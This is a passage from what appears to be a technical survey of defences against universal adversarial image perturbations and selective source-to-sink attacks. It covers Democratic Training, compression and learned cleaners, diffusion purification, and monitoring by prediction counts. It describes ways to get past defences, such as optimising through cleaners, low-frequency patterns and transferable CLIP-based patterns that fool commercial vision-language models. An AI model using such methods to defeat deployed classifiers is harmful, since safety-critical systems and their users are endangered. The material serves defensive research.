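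At a budget of 111.7, the attacker can change each pixel value by up to almost 44% of its full range, and the pattern dominates the original picture. All these budgets are upper limits on what an attack needs, since a better search might find a weaker pattern that works. Mummadi and colleagues also used only one target scene and tested each pattern on 16 images.

The 95% criterion also limits what these results show, because the budget needed to replace a whole scene may differ from the budget needed to remove a few people from it. Mummadi and colleagues mention earlier work in which a universal perturbation hid nearby pedestrians from an undefended segmentation network. That attack is closer to a selective one, because it could succeed while most pixels keep their labels, but they did not repeat it on the hardened networks.

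In the last column of the table, the two training methods rank in the opposite order. This fits the third section's explanation that shared training mostly protects against added features. A universal attacker can only add features, but an attacker who knows the image can also erase the ones already there. In the Cityscapes example, the universal perturbation compensates for this limit by adding stronger patterns from the target scene.

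A source-to-sink attacker falls between these two cases, knowing the image's class but not the image itself. If the arrow on every "turn right" sign appeared in roughly the same place, a fixed pattern could weaken the arrow as well as add features of "turn left". Shared training might then protect less well than one would expect from the Cityscapes figures. This conjecture applies most to classes whose images look alike, and traffic signs were the easiest images to attack selectively in the experiments by Benz and colleagues.

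### How Democratic Training repairs a network

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* focuses on targeted patterns. The method fine-tunes a network on images altered to lower the entropy of a deep layer, so that a few features dominate that layer.

The idea came from comparing clean images, the same images with a targeted pattern added, and the pattern alone. In the early layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy. Their entropy began to differ in the middle layers and differed clearly in the deep ones, where the entropy of perturbed images was close to that of the pattern alone. This agrees with the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues about dominant features.

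The repair repeats three steps on a small set of clean images:

1. For each image in a batch, calculate how the entropy of the last pooling or dense layer depends on every pixel, and change the pixels to lower it. Clip the total change to the budget, and repeat this several times.
2. Run the network on the clean images and on their low-entropy versions, and compute the loss for both.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the combined loss.

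The combined loss for a clean image x and its low-entropy version x′, both with the correct label y, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,L(\theta, x', y) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta, x, y)$$

where L is the cross-entropy and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the altered images count. The first term falls only if the network still finds the right label when a few features dominate, so it has to rely on more of the others. The second term preserves accuracy on clean images.

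The altered images used in Democratic Training do not depend on any target class. Several other defences compute patterns for each possible target, which takes a lot of computation when there are 1,000 classes. Democratic Training took between 7 and 36 minutes per network on one graphics card. Across the tested networks, it reduced the average entropy difference between clean and perturbed images from 16.7% to 0.2%.

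### Old patterns and new ones

Sun, Sun and Zhao, who developed the method, tested it on seven convolutional networks. For each network, they computed patterns for eight randomly chosen target classes. Their success rate is the share of images outside the target class that the network assigns to the target, so it averages over every source class.

The table gives this rate before the repair, after the repair with what appear to be the same patterns, and after the repair with new patterns computed on the repaired network. ASL is a dataset of hand signs for letters, and Caltech101 contains photographs of 101 kinds of objects.

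| Network and dataset | Before repair | Old patterns, after repair | New patterns, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| MobileNet, ASL | 99.7% | 0.4% | 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 84.2% | 1.8% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-50, EuroSAT | 78.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 3.1% | – |

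The reported average attack success rate fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, although the rounded rates in the third column average 2.6%. Average accuracy under attack rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, and clean accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. These results are impressive against an attacker who computed a pattern before the repair and cannot update it.

An attacker with access to the repaired network does much better. On the six networks with new patterns, success averaged 23.6%, about nine times the rate for the old patterns on the same networks, and the highest rate was 40.9%. Success on these six networks averaged 77.0% before the repair, so the defence still helps considerably. But on EuroSAT, a pattern can still send more than a third of all satellite images to one chosen class, which is a serious attack.

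Even the new patterns may not be the strongest available. Most came from one attack algorithm, but Sun, Sun and Zhao also tried two others on the repaired ImageNet ResNet-50. One reached 16.5%, compared with 11.5% for the main algorithm, although it had been weaker than the main algorithm before the repair. The other reached 1.1%. An attacker would choose the algorithm that works best, so the rates in the last column are lower limits on what an adaptive attack can achieve.

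Sun, Sun and Zhao tried another adaptive attack, in which the attacker also controls the entropy while computing the pattern. At one setting, the pattern kept the layer's entropy at 7.07, close to the clean value of 7.1, and still succeeded on 75.9% of images on the original ResNet-50. On the repaired network, success stayed below 1% at every setting. This suggests that the repair also protects against patterns that don't visibly lower the entropy. However, the attacker again appears to have computed these patterns on the original network. A harder test would compute them on the repaired network while still controlling the entropy.

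The budget also affects the result. The repair used a budget of 10, while Benz and colleagues built their source-to-sink patterns with a budget of 15. At 15, targeted patterns on the ImageNet ResNet-50 succeeded on 91.3% of images before the repair and 11.5% after it. Accuracy under these patterns recovered only to 36.4%, compared with about 71% on clean images. Most of the remaining errors therefore went to classes other than the target.

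Democratic Training is less effective when the attacker accepts any wrong label. Untargeted patterns changed the labels of 90.7% of images on average before Democratic Training and 30.0% after it. On VGG-19, they still changed 55.9% after it. Sun, Sun and Zhao suspect this is because untargeted patterns separate the entropies of clean and perturbed images less clearly. In VGG-19, the two sets of entropies overlapped.

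### Comparison with other defences

The next table compares Democratic Training with eight alternatives. The first three fine-tune the network on adversarial examples. One uses untargeted examples, another uses examples aimed at the attacker's target, and the third uses examples made from ten precomputed universal patterns. TRADES is the form of per-instance training mentioned in the previous section. Selective feature regeneration repairs features inside the network, and the two norm-based methods limit the size of feature vectors. DensePure removes noise from the image several times and takes a majority vote. The published averages cover seven networks for Democratic Training and apparently six for most of the others.

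| Defence | Target success | Accuracy under attack | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 12.6% | – |
| Democratic Training | 2.8% | 69.3% | −2 points |
| Fine-tuning, untargeted examples | 45.5% | 29.5% | −16.8 points |
| Fine-tuning, targeted examples | 16.7% | 46.4% | −10.4 points |
| Fine-tuning, precomputed patterns | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0.0 points |
| TRADES | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 points |
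| Selective feature regeneration | 1.1% | 46.8% | −2.2 points |
| Feature norm clipping | 55.9% | 15.0% | −7.3 points |
| Feature norm suppression | 62.3% | 14.9% | −1.3 points |
| DensePure | 1.0% | 80.2% | −12.1 points |

The poor results for adversarial fine-tuning do not contradict the successes of adversarial training in the third section. For a fair comparison, Sun, Sun and Zhao gave each fine-tuning method the same small set of clean images as Democratic Training, at most 5% of the training data, while Mummadi and colleagues trained for 65 passes over CIFAR-10. The table therefore shows that adversarial examples are a poor way to repair a network quickly with little data, not that adversarial training fails against targeted universal patterns.

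Fine-tuning on precomputed patterns failed on 22.3% of images even though the defender knew the target class, which a real defender rarely would. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the same weakness with untargeted patterns.

TRADES and DensePure have lower target success and higher accuracy under attack than Democratic Training, so the argument for Democratic Training is that it loses little clean accuracy. But the figures for TRADES and DensePure are hard to reconcile with the others. The original networks average about 83% clean accuracy, or 81% without the CIFAR-10 network. Losing 11 or 12 points would leave these two defences at roughly 70%, yet both reportedly exceed 80% under attack. A universal perturbation should not make a network ten points more accurate, so these two averages probably cover a different selection of networks.

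Target success alone is not enough to judge a defence. With selective feature regeneration, the pattern almost never produces the chosen label, but the network still misclassifies more than half of the perturbed images. Such a defence might stop a car from reading a "turn right" sign as "turn left", so the source-to-sink attack would fail by its own measure, but the car might still misread the sign as some third instruction.

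Sun, Sun and Zhao describe recomputed patterns only for Democratic Training, so the other rows don't show how each defence would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. This matters because adaptation greatly raised the success rate against Democratic Training. They also left transformers, the architecture behind many current vision systems, to future work.

### Patterns from another network

A pattern made for one network may fail on another for reasons unrelated to any defence. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, using undefended ImageNet networks and a perturbation budget of 10. For eight target classes, their most effective directly optimised patterns sent about 78% of images to the target on the networks used to compute them. Patterns computed on ResNet-50 averaged about 12% on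 three other networks, and patterns from VGG-19 succeeded less than 1% of the time on the same three.

This is a reason to treat tests with old patterns cautiously. Fine-tuning changes a network less than switching to another design does, but it can still make a targeted pattern ineffective without removing the underlying weakness. The gap between old and new patterns in the Democratic Training experiments is consistent with this.

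Weng and colleagues also tested defended ResNet-50 networks, but only with untargeted patterns built on an undefended ResNet-50, without access to the defended networks. One set of patterns changed 94.8% of labels on the undefended network and between 12.8% and 24.9% on four adversarially trained ones. With a purifier in front of the classifier, the rate was 23.2%. Training on images with altered artistic styles was much less effective, with rates of 45.1% and 74.4%. Adversarial training had the lowest fooling rates overall.

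Newer attacks transfer much better. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compute targeted universal patterns using CLIP, a public model that represents images and text in the same space. The attacker needs the class names and a public collection of images, but no access to the target network or its training data. The method adjusts the pattern until the direction in which it moves each image in CLIP's space aligns with the direction from the text of the image's original label to the text of the target label. During this process, it randomly scales, rotates and shifts the perturbed images so that the pattern does not depend too closely on CLIP.

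Across 85 normally trained models, including transformers, the best success rates were 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 85.1% on ImageNet. The patterns also worked on commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images, succeeding up to 80% of the time on systems that included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Changing the wording of the class labels reduced success by no more than 5%. Developers who keep a network's weights secret therefore can't assume that targeted patterns made on other networks will fail. However, these best-case figures are little evidence of how hardened networks would perform.

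For vision-language systems, the evidence on defences mostly concerns untargeted attacks. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) built universal patterns that work across many versions of CLIP and the systems that use it. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP resisted patterns that limit the change to each pixel, but not patterns that limit only the overall size of the change (its L2 norm) or patches that cover part of the image. An attacker could therefore get around the defence by switching to one of these. A source-to-sink attacker has the same option, as the printed patches in the second section show.

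*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that process several images at once. Two defences that look for suspicious series of queries reduced the attack's success rate from 73.4% to about 70%. The attacker learns the patterns on a public model and doesn't need to query the system under attack, so there is no suspicious series to find. The tests counted any incorrect answer as a success, so they don't measure how well a defence would stop one chosen answer either.

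### Do hardened networks still have shared weaknesses?

Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause of universal vulnerability in networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They computed an adversarial perturbation for each test image, found the five directions that best summarised these perturbations, and tested random combinations of those directions as universal patterns. The combinations fooled an ordinary network on 36% of images on average, and an adversarially trained network on only 1.7%.

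Gupta and colleagues also examined the boundaries between pairs of digits. A flat surface closely fitted 38 of 81 boundaries in the ordinary network and none in the adversarially trained one. Flat boundaries help a universal attacker because the same shift moves many images across them. The researchers conclude that adversarial training removes the shared directions, so no single pattern can fool the network often.

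The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. A random combination of directions is a weak attack, and an optimiser might find a far better pattern. The five directions also summarise perturbations from all ten digits together, so they could miss the kind of direction a selective attacker needs, one that works for most images of one digit but for no other digit. The Cityscapes and ImageNet results are stronger evidence that adversarial training protects against universal patterns, because the attackers there optimised the patterns or tested them on much harder images.

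### What an average over source classes conceals

A success rate of 2.8% sounds low enough to protect every class, but it's an average over many sources. Write S for the success rate of one pattern, κ_c for the share of images from class c that it sends to the target, and C for the number of classes. If all classes are equally frequent, then

$$S = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \neq \text{target}} \kappa_c \qquad \text{so} \qquad \kappa_s \le (C-1)\,S$$

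for any source class s. Unlike the limit from overall accuracy in the previous section, this one needs no assumption about the other classes, because none of the shares can be negative.

On CIFAR-10, old patterns succeeded on 3.1% of images after Democratic Training. At that rate, a pattern could send up to 28% of one class to the target if it had no effect on the other eight source classes. The ASL dataset has 29 equally frequent classes, so a rate of 0.4% could mean success on about 11% of one class. With new patterns, the ASL rate was 17.4%, which is enough to send every image of four classes to the target. On ImageNet's validation set, the ResNet-50's rate of 0.2% amounts to about 100 images, as many as two classes contain.

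These are extreme cases, but real attacks do affect classes very unevenly. The weight-based attack by Gupta and colleagues, which uses a separate untargeted pattern for each class, fooled an undefended VGG-16 on 46% of ImageNet images on average. The rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. The same classes tended to be vulnerable on another network, with an average difference of only 11 percentage points per class between the two networks. Success also varies by target. The CLIP-based attack on CIFAR-100 succeeded between 40.5% and 93.6% of the time depending on the target class, so an average over eight random targets can miss the easiest ones.

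Separate rates for each source class would remove this uncertainty for the tested patterns, but would still not show what a source-to-sink attacker can achieve. A pattern for all classes has to compromise between them, while an attacker interested in one class can use the whole budget on it. Published results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 15 allow only a rough comparison, because the experiments used different classes and attack settings. Patterns aimed at all classes sent 91.3% of images to the target. In the loss comparison by Benz and colleagues, patterns aimed at one source class sent 98.0% of that class's images to the sink without the loss for other classes, and 80.5% with it.

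On an undefended network, then, having to spare other classes hinders the attacker more than concentrating on one class helps. Democratic Training could change this balance, because it teaches a network to resist patterns that dominate the image, whereas a selective pattern must let most images' own features determine the prediction. If such a pattern lowers the entropy less than an ordinary targeted one, the low-entropy training images may resemble it poorly, and the defence may be less effective against it. This concern is realistic because the defence is also weaker against untargeted patterns, which lower the entropy less clearly too.

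## Can the perturbation be removed from the image or its features?

Cleaning methods try to remove a perturbation before the classifier assigns a label, usually without changing the classifier's weights. They rely on some property that distinguishes the perturbation from the image, such as fine detail, a resemblance to known patterns or unusually strong features. A source-to-sink pattern may well have the same property, since the attacker adds it at full strength to every image, including those whose labels it doesn't change. But the experiments below used perturbations that were not designed to leave any class unaffected, so applying their results to source-to-sink patterns remains a hypothesis.

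### Compression and smoothing

The simplest cleaners are ordinary image-processing steps such as JPEG compression. JPEG divides an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and rewrites each block as a sum of waves, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to fine checks (high frequencies). It then rounds the strength of each wave, generally more coarsely for the finer ones. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) reports that 56.5% of the high-frequency energy survives at a quality setting of 50, compared with at least 95% of the low-frequency energy.

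The first tests used perturbations made for single images. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) found that compression often restored much of the lost accuracy when the perturbation was small, but not when it was larger. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the benefit mainly to the suppression of high frequencies.

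*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tested such steps on universal patterns for GoogLeNet. The table gives the fooling ratio for patterns from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' original algorithm and for "activation patterns", which maximise activity inside the network. A bilateral filter averages neighbouring pixels of similar value, which keeps edges sharp. Total-variation minimisation produces a smoother image close to the original, and quilting rebuilds the image from small pieces of clean ones. The last row is for a learned cleaner, described below.

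| Cleaner | Clean accuracy | Fooling, original algorithm | Fooling, activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 67.5% | 42.6% | 61.4% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 64.2% | 31.4% | 44.6% |
| 3-bit colour depth | 63.2% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| Bilateral filter | 60.3% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 50.5% | 26.2% | 30.9% |
| Quilting | 51.3% | 25.8% | 34.8% |
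| Perturbation rectifying network | 68.9% | 21.4% | 52.5% |

The bilateral filter works best on average against both kinds of pattern, but it lowers clean accuracy by more than 9 points. Quilting and total-variation minimisation would probably reduce clean accuracy less if the network were trained on transformed images, but the network in this test was not.

Reducing the colour depth barely helps, probably because rounding preserves the average change in pixel values. With 3 bits, each colour channel has eight levels about 36 apart. If a pattern adds 10 to a pixel, rounding usually hides the change, but in about 27% of cases it pushes the pixel up a whole level, so the average change over many pixels is still about 10.

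JPEG's benefit depends on the network. In the same study, activation patterns fooled ResNet-152 on 37.3% of images with or without JPEG compression at quality 50. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2019) also reports no gain from JPEG on ResNet-152.

An attacker can get past these cleaning methods without access to the defended system. In *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020), a pattern learned on VGG-16 was used against a ResNet-50 protected by smoothing, JPEG compression or total-variation minimisation. Accuracy fell to around 50%, and to nearly 20% when the pattern was twice as large.

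### Does a selective pattern need fine detail?

Compression and smoothing assume that the perturbation consists mostly of high frequencies. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, found that this is true of patterns that fool a model on most images. When they forced a pattern to be smooth, it fooled the model on far fewer images. When they removed its low frequencies, its fooling ratio on VGG-19 fell only from 94.4% to 90.1%.

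They attribute this to the network's reliance on high frequencies. They combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. To a person, the result looks like the first photograph, but at one setting VGG-19 gave it the second photograph's label in 20.4% of cases and the first's in 0.5%.

The finding may not apply to a source-to-sink attacker, who doesn't need to fool the classifier on most images. A smoother pattern that works on fewer images would suit the attacker if those images belonged to the source class. Zhang and colleagues also found large differences between classes. A pattern aimed at "red panda" succeeded on about 40% of images in the most resistant classes and on 100% in the least resistant. The resistant classes had fine, repetitive textures, such as a peacock's feathers, while the vulnerable ones had smooth surfaces, such as a white washbasin.

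An attacker could therefore pick a smooth source class among textured ones and get some selectivity without extra effort. If a smoother pattern were enough for such a source, JPEG would remove less of it. This is a hypothesis, because the main experiments did not measure the frequencies of selective patterns. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) applied the same idea to single images, on the grounds that denoising typically leaves low frequencies intact. An ordinary attack that learned only from the model's outputs made no progress against JPEG or 3-bit colour, which is why an attacker might restrict the search to low frequencies.

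### Learning to remove the pattern

A cleaner can also learn what universal patterns look like. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, put a small network, the perturbation rectifying network, in front of the classifier. It takes in an image and outputs a corrected image of the same size. They trained it as follows:

1. Compute 25 strong universal patterns against the classifier and set five aside for testing.
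2. Combine the other 20 at random to make synthetic patterns, for a total of 250.
3. Add these patterns to about half of 200,000 training images.
4. Pass each image through the rectifier and the classifier, and adjust only the rectifier, so that the final label matches the one the classifier gave the clean image.

Step 4 minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(R(x_i')),\ \hat{k}(x_i)\big)$$

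where R is the rectifier, f(·) is the classifier's output, x_i′ is the clean or perturbed training image and k̂(x_i) is the label of the clean version. The loss rewards a correct label, so the cleaned image does not have to match the original pixel by pixel.

Their main score, restoration, is the accuracy on a set of half clean and half perturbed images, divided by the normal clean accuracy. Even an undefended network scores fairly well on this measure. In the tests by Borkar and colleagues, ResNet-152 correctly classified 79% of clean images and 27% of perturbed ones. The average is 53%, which gives a restoration score of 67%. If a cleaner doesn't lower accuracy on clean images, a score of r means that accuracy on perturbed images is 2r − 1 times the normal accuracy.

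With a budget of 10, the rectifier scored 95.6% on GoogLeNet, 93.6% on CaffeNet and 90.3% on VGG-F when tested on new images and the five unseen patterns. Adding a detector that sends only suspicious images to the rectifier raised these scores slightly. The scores fell when the training patterns came from a different network. A rectifier trained on GoogLeNet's patterns scored only 69.3% against CaffeNet's patterns.

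The rectifier therefore relies on new patterns resembling its training patterns. The earlier table supports this: with the rectifier in place, the fooling ratio was 21.4% for patterns from the algorithm it had trained on and 52.5% for activation patterns. Weng and colleagues found a similar gap with a different learned cleaner, the neural representation purifier. Its fooling ratios were 41% to 48% for patterns that maximise the network's activity and 15% to 28% for patterns built with other losses. The activity-based patterns fooled networks adversarially trained with a per-pixel limit on 8% to 14% of images. All these attacks were built without taking the defence into account.

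Source-to-sink patterns are made with another loss, so a rectifier trained on ordinary patterns may fail to remove them. A developer could add them to the training set, but the 43 traffic-sign classes form 1,806 source-sink pairs, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 999,000. The patterns may share enough structure for a small sample of pairs to suffice. Testing the rectifier on pairs left out of training would show whether they do.

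Incomplete cleaning can also turn a broad attack into a selective one. Suppose, as in the linear example of the second section, that a "turn right" sign has a margin of 1.7 over "turn left" and a stop sign has a margin of 7. A targeted pattern that favours "turn left" by 8 makes the classifier misread both. A cleaner that removes three quarters of this effect leaves a shift of 2, which still flips the "turn right" sign but not the stop sign. Average accuracy looks almost fully restored even though the selective attack remains.

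### Regenerating features

Selective feature regeneration works inside the classifier. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters, each of which responds to a small local pattern. Borkar and colleagues show that the change e_m in a filter's output under a perturbation r satisfies

$$\|e_m\|_\infty \le \|W_m\|_1\,\|r\|_p$$

where ‖W_m‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the filter's weights. If a filter's weights add up to 3, a perturbation of at most 10 per pixel can change its output by up to 30. If they add up to 0.5, the limit is 5. The sum therefore ranks the filters by how much a perturbation could disturb them, without any attack.

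To check the ranking, they removed the perturbation's effect from half of the first layer's filters, starting with the most vulnerable. On 1,000 images, this alone raised CaffeNet's accuracy from 10% to 56%, close to the 58% it reached on clean images. The test used the clean values, which a real defence does not have, so the method has to estimate them:

1. In up to six layers, select the half of the filters with the largest weight sums.
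2. Pass their outputs through a small trainable network, the regeneration unit, and leave the other filters alone.
3. Train the units on clean and perturbed images with correct labels, while keeping the original classifier fixed.

The training used 2,000 synthetic patterns made from 25 real ones. With a budget of 10, ResNet-152's accuracy on perturbed images rose from 27.0% to 76.1%, and CaffeNet's from 10.9% to 54.2%.

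Benz and colleagues ran their source-to-sink experiments at a budget of 15, so it matters how well a cleaner works on patterns stronger than its training examples. The next table gives restoration scores on CaffeNet for two cleaners trained at a budget of 10.

| Budget of the attack | No defence | Rectifying network | Feature regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.6% | 93.6% | 97.6% |
| 15 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.2% |
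| 20 | 52.5% | 55.5% | 89.6% |
| 25 | 51.9% | 52.6% | 85.4% |

The rectifier barely works at 15. Its score means that perturbed images keep only about a fifth of their normal accuracy, compared with about nine tenths with feature regeneration. Regeneration also worked against six kinds of universal attack it had not been trained on, scoring 84.0% to 97.6%.

The inequality also holds for selective patterns, since it depends only on the perturbation's size. But it only limits how much each filter's output can change and does not identify the filters an attack uses. A pattern that shifts only the border between "turn right" and "turn left" might work through filters that the method does not regenerate. The regeneration units were trained on patterns that disturb every class, and it is unknown whether they would repair the smaller, more specific changes that a selective pattern makes.

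### Limiting strong features

Other feature-based cleaners limit how strongly any one part of the image can influence the decision. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents one for adversarial patches. Late in a typical network, each image position has a feature vector, and the network averages these vectors before choosing a class. A patch affects only a few positions, so its vectors must be very long to dominate the average.

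Their method, feature norm clipping, shortens any vector longer than α times the average length:

$$g_{i,j} = \frac{f_{i,j}}{\|f_{i,j}\|}\,\min\big(\|f_{i,j}\|,\ \alpha\,\overline{\|f\|}\big)$$

For example, suppose that 45 of 49 vectors have length 1 and support the correct class, while the four vectors at the patch have length 20 and support the attacker's class. The attacker's class leads by 80 to 45. The average length is 2.55, so clipping with α = 1 shortens each of the four patch vectors to 2.55. The total for the attacker's class falls to about 10, and the correct class leads with 45.

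On ImageNet, a patch covering 5% of the image reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.3%. With clipping at α = 1.1, accuracy under attack was about 60%, and clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.3%. These patches were optimised against the network with the clipping layers in place, so the test was adaptive. The later feature norm suppressing method extends the approach, and its code release, *FNS* by jschenthu, includes three variants.

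Yu and colleagues state that the long vectors appear only when a perturbation is confined to a small area. A faint pattern over the whole image can instead change every vector a little. This probably explains why the two norm-based methods did poorly against the full-image targeted patterns in the previous section, and it gives no reason to expect them to do better against a full-image source-to-sink pattern.

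The printed source-to-sink patches of Benz and colleagues are a better match. The argument for long vectors is based on comparing the score of the attacker's class with that of the image's own class, so it should apply to source images even if the patch leaves all other images unaffected. Clipping also worked against patches made for one image at a time, with an accuracy of 50.6%, compared with 58.3% against universal patches. Norm clipping may therefore stop a selective patch, though this too is a hypothesis.

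### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove random noise step by step. Diffusion purification uses it as a cleaner. The defender first drowns the perturbation in noise and then lets the model turn the result back into a natural-looking image. The first step produces

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{a}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-a}\;n$$

where n is random Gaussian noise and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. More noise hides the perturbation better but also erases more of the picture, so the model may invent details that belong to another class.

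This method assumes only that the pattern looks unnatural, whichever attack produced it. With pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, a budget of 10 becomes 0.078. For a = 0.96, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, so it easily hides the change to any single pixel. But if the pattern brightens a region of 100 × 100 pixels evenly, averaging over the region reduces the noise to 0.002, and the shift of 0.078 is still easy to detect. The model will then remove the shift only if it assigns such brightness a low probability. Smooth patterns may therefore survive purification better than fine ones, as with JPEG. If a selective pattern can be smooth, both kinds of cleaner may be less effective against it.

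DensePure's majority vote over several runs helps only if most runs succeed on the given image. If each of 11 runs has a 40% chance of giving the sink label and otherwise gives the right one, the vote is wrong about 25% of the time, but this rises to about 75% if the chance is 60%. Voting could therefore lower accuracy on a hard source class while raising average accuracy.

Sun, Sun and Zhao do not describe recomputing any patterns against DensePure, so the low target success against it in the previous section does not show how it would perform against an adaptive attacker.

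### Attacking through the cleaner

The main objection to cleaning is that an attacker who knows the cleaner can treat it as the first part of the classifier. For a source-to-sink attack, the attacker replaces x + δ with R(x + δ) throughout the loss from the second section, for both source images and the others. The optimiser then looks for a pattern that, after cleaning, still sends source images to the sink class and leaves the other classes unaffected.

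Some cleaners appear to resist attack because they deprive the optimiser of a useful gradient, which is known as gradient masking. Rounding does this because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. The vulnerability is still there, but the usual search cannot find it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced a way round this, which Yu and colleagues used in their tests. The attacker runs the real cleaner to compute the output, but computes the gradient as if the cleaner had left the image unchanged.

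Defences had failed in similar ways before. Akhtar and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that defeated defensive distillation, an early hardening method that trains a network on another network's output probabilities. Akhtar and colleagues also concede that an attacker who knows their rectifier can attack it and the classifier as one network. They reply that the defender can keep the rectifier secret, and that stronger perturbations are easier to detect.

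Borkar and colleagues carried out this attack on CaffeNet. With access to the rectifier's gradients, the attacker reached a fooling ratio of 87%, compared with 90% on the undefended network. Yu and colleagues found that local gradient smoothing, which cleans patches from images, also failed against patches optimised through it, with ResNet-50's accuracy at 1.0% or less.

One answer is to train the cleaner against such attacks. Borkar and colleagues computed new patterns against their defended network, trained the regeneration units on them and repeated the process. The fooling ratio then stayed at or below 42%, even after 600 passes of the attack. This is an improvement, but the final attack used the same algorithm that produced the training patterns, and a defence easily overfits to one kind of pattern, as earlier sections showed.

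Their results on ResNet-152 also show how weak an attack with full access can be. An adaptive attack on a guided denoiser, a network that cleans the image before classification, left accuracy at 68.9%. But patterns that a different algorithm built against the undefended network gave the same denoiser a restoration score of 66.3%. If the denoiser does no harm to clean images, this score means an accuracy of only about 26% on perturbed ones. The attack built without knowledge of the denoiser did far more damage than the one optimised through it, so 68.9% is a poor guide to worst-case accuracy.

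Keeping the cleaner secret is a weaker defence, because an attacker can build a similar one and hope that the pattern transfers, or attack without building one, as in the decision-based attack above. Random noise, as in diffusion purification, makes each gradient unreliable. The attacker can average gradients over many draws of the noise, but must also trace them back through every denoising step. Diffusion purifiers later attacked in this way were less robust to per-image perturbations than the first evaluations had suggested.

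The computation needed to attack through a slow purifier protects a system less well against universal patterns than against per-image ones, because a source-to-sink attacker has to run the purifier only while computing the pattern, not for each image.

The cleaner may respond differently to the same pattern on different images. This could make it harder for an adaptive source-to-sink attack to leave the other classes unaffected, a difficulty these experiments did not measure. This variation could also help the attacker if the cleaner removes the pattern well from most classes but poorly from the source class.

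### Per-class limits with a cleaner

The fourth section derived limits on source fooling from a network's error on the source class. These limits also hold for a classifier with a deterministic cleaner, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same image. The combination is simply another classifier, g(x) = k̂(R(x)), so

$$\kappa_t(\delta) \;\le\; \Pr\big(g(x+\delta) \neq s \;\big|\; y = s\big) \;\le\; U_s(g) \;\le\; A_s(g)$$

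where s is the source class and the budget applies to δ before cleaning. The risks U_s(g) and A_s(g) must come from attacks on the whole combination. A developer cannot measure the classifier's robustness and the cleaner's success separately and then combine the two figures.

Cleaning can enlarge a change. In the 3-bit example, rounding can turn a change of 10 into a change of 36, so a classifier that withstands every perturbation up to 10 may fail on the rounded image. Cleaning also means that a universal pattern δ no longer changes every image in the same way, because R(x + δ) − R(x) usually differs from image to image. The classifier's robustness to fixed patterns therefore does not show that the combined system is robust. The cleaner may also damage clean source images, and any errors this causes count towards the combined system's error.

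The same limits hold on average over the noise for a randomised cleaner, such as a diffusion purifier, if the attacker fixes the pattern before the defender draws the noise. Running the cleaner once per image gives only a rough estimate of that average when a class has few test images, as in ImageNet's validation set.

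## Would a detector notice a perturbation that leaves most classes alone?

Selective attacks leave most predictions unchanged, partly to avoid suspicion. Whether this works depends on what the defender monitors, because the perturbation still alters the pixels of every image that carries it and changes how often the classifier outputs the source and sink labels.

### Counting predictions

The simplest monitor counts how often the classifier outputs each label. Suppose that all C classes are equally common, the classifier makes few errors on clean images, and the attacker adds the pattern to every image. Normally, each class receives about 1/C of the predictions. During an attack, the sink's share is about

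$$q = \frac{1 + \kappa_t + (C-2)\,\kappa_{nt}}{C}$$

The 1 stands for real sink images, assuming the classifier still recognises them. The source fooling ratio κ_t covers the source images, and the last term covers the other C − 2 classes. The ImageNet patterns of Benz and colleagues had a source fooling ratio of about 75% and a spillover of about 16%, so the sink's share rises from 0.1% to about 16%.

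If the images are independent, the number K of sink predictions among n images follows a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(K \ge c) = \sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

Without an attack, q is 1/C. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes receives at least four of 60 predictions. Without an attack, a given class reaches four about five times in ten million, so the overall chance of a false alarm is below 1 in 2,000. During the attack, the sink receives about ten of the 60 predictions, and the monitor raises an alarm 99% of the time.

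The table shows roughly how many images a monitor needs to detect the sink's excess with 99% probability while keeping the chance of a false alarm for any class below 1%. The traffic-sign rows use the VGG-16 results.

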